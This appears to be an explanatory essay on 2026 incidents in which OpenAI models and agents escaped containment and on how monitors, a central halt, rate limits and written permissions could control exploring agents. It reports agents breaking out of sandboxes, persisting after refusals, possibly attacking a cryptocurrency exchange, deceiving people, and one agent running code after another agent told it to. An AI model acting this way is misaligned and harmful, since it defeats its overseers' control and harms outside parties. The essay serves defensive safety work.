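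OpenAI published this account on July 20 and reported no serious circumvention since the model had returned to use several weeks earlier. That same day, its investigators linked a different model to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had learned to monitor a persistent model in one part of its work, but another part was running without those monitors.

### A second escape and a second pause

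In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation and wider monitoring. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now required monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on a search task got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The automatic shutdown had failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after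 a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes. The incident, a few questions to a chatbot, was also much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, although one case isn't enough to tell whether quick detection kept it small. Stopping the activity, however, took far too long. Under the August rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

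The monitors may also have missed something. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's report covers everything that happened that weekend.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, which had published a 186-page risk report, argued in August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI's second escape didn't involve Anthropic's safeguards, so it doesn't refute this argument, but it shows how hard it is to know in advance that safeguards will hold.

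### What OpenAI has measured and what it has only announced

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards now in place. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train with no live internet access. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these layers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job.

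A central system can also stop any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it, and also ends if the central system breaks down. The halt acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI reports | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
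| Offline training behind separated networks | Its strongest models keep testing the boundary | Announced, with some findings from the tests |
| The software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold | Measured in a test built after the July incident |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Staff would have received an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face | Measured after the fact |
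| The same monitoring, in September | An alert within 15 minutes | One live case |
| Monitoring of whole sessions | Only low-severity actions got past it | Measured on a small set of replays |
| Central halt | Output stops within 35 seconds | Announced as a specification |

Containment tests do seem to find real problems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings of its testing agents. But these tests can't prove that no holes remain, since a more capable model may succeed on its first attempt even after a hundred earlier attempts have found nothing.

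The 100-fold reduction is the most impressive number in the table. If agents compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs without the safeguards, that reduction would bring the rate down to 0.1%. However, the test used cybersecurity exercises. Instructions written for an assistant that serves a user may be less effective for an agent with no user request to follow.

The claim about the earlier alert also needs some caution, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour in past records. Testing them on the same incident is therefore easier than testing them on a new kind of failure. The live case in September is better evidence of detection, but it is only one case.

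Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. A detector inspects the model's internal activity for every token it produces, which is roughly a word or part of a word. The detector passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The system is practical only if the detector passes on a small share of cases. An exploring agent constantly does unfamiliar things, so it might trigger the slower investigators more often, though OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover such agents.

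OpenAI also wants any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning to have structured safety documents before it continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal the company has not yet reached.

### How long does it take to stop an agent?

The 35-second halt solves only the last part of the problem. Between the first harmful action and the end of the run, someone or something has to raise an alert, decide that it is serious and carry out the halt. If an agent takes $r$ actions per minute, the number it can take in the meantime is about

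$$n = r\,(t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}}).$$

Suppose the alert takes 15 minutes, as it did in September, the staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds. The total is about 45.6 minutes, and the halt is just over 1% of it. An agent that acts every five seconds can act about 547 times in that period, or about 1,987 times if the decision takes two and a half hours.

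Automatic halts can remove most of the delay, but they also stop harmless work whenever the alarm is false. Alternatively, an engineer could let an exploring agent read at full speed but make at most one lasting change every ten minutes. The agent could then make at most five changes before the first halt and 17 before the later one. Such a limit is well suited to exploration before a task exists, since nobody is waiting for a result.

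A rate limit doesn't help when a single action can do the harm. Monitoring can cut short an intrusion that would otherwise last for days, but an email to every supplier goes out in a second. The sandbox boundary has to block actions like that in advance.

### Monitoring without a task to compare with

Some monitors, such as Ning and colleagues', check an agent's actions against the user's task. Before a task arrives, they have nothing to check against, so they can't distinguish a suspicious visit to the payroll records from ordinary exploration.

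A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour instead will produce too many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, five of which are harmful. A monitor that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 104 alarms, of which 100 are false. If the agent is trying one new function after another and the monitor flags 10% of its harmless actions, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for the same four real ones, and few reviewers would keep reading them carefully.

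Reading the agent's reasoning may not help much either. An agent that plans to cheat on a task may write that plan down, as some agents in the July incident did. But an explorer might write only that it wants to see what a button does, whether the button opens a report or emails every supplier. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also warned that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

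Some checks work even when the agent has no task. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Disabling a monitor is wrong whatever the agent is doing, and so is wiping a live database that nobody has agreed to lose. But "unauthorised" only has meaning if someone has decided what is authorised, so a person has to write down what the agent may and may not do before it gets a task.

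The written limits for the accounting software might look like this example. None of the incidents above tested limits of this kind on an agent without a task.

| Question | Limit for Monday | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the agent read? | Menus, help pages and invoices, but no payslips or bank details | The account's permissions |
| What may it change? | Only the practice records that an engineer has created | The account's permissions |
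| Whom may it contact? | Nobody outside the company and no other agent | A network filter |
| How much may it do? | 2,000 actions in all, with at most one lasting change every ten minutes | A counter that the agent can't edit |
| When must it stop? | When the budget runs out, or when it tries again to get past a refusal | The program that runs the agent |

The monitor's job is then simpler, because it can check each action against the list, usually without guessing what the agent intends. For example, it can see whether a connection goes to a permitted address. The monitor still needs judgement for whatever the list can't express precisely, such as whether the agent's notes contain more personal data than necessary.

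The list should name what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Nobody at AISI had anticipated that an agent would use its internet access to deceive real people, so a list of prohibitions might have left that out. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked many of those actions without anyone having to foresee them. But an address the agent needs may also let it reach strangers, such as a software download site that hosts discussions with maintainers.

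Strict limits can prevent the agent from exploring what its later task requires. If Tuesday's job involves payroll, an agent that couldn't open payslips on Monday will have learned nothing about them. The limits are still safer, because someone can lift them on Tuesday for a known purpose and a narrower set of records, while a leak of bank details on Monday can't be undone.

The rule about refusals matters because the long-running model differed from its predecessors mainly in that it kept trying after the sandbox had blocked it. An exploring agent has no task that depends on getting past a refusal, so it can record that this account can't open that page and move on. The first refusal doesn't have to end the session, since a single attempt may be an honest mistake, but a second attempt by another route should.

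That rule would conflict with Ye and colleagues' coverage score if a designer used the score unchanged, because it counts an action only after the agent has carried it out. The agent would gain from a locked page only by finding a way in. Counting a refused action as discovered would remove this incentive to break in. The designer could also remove it by leaving forbidden pages and actions off the list of checkpoints, as long as the agent can't earn reward for them in some other way.

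The limits also have to cover instructions that the agent finds while exploring. In the July incident, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was outside its instructions, but it went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task and permissions. An exploring agent has no original task to stay within, and it reads far more unfamiliar text than an agent with one narrow job. If an invoice contained a request to email the supplier list, the agent could mistake it for its assignment. The written limits should therefore specify who may assign a task and through which channel, and the agent should record instructions that arrive any other way without acting on them.
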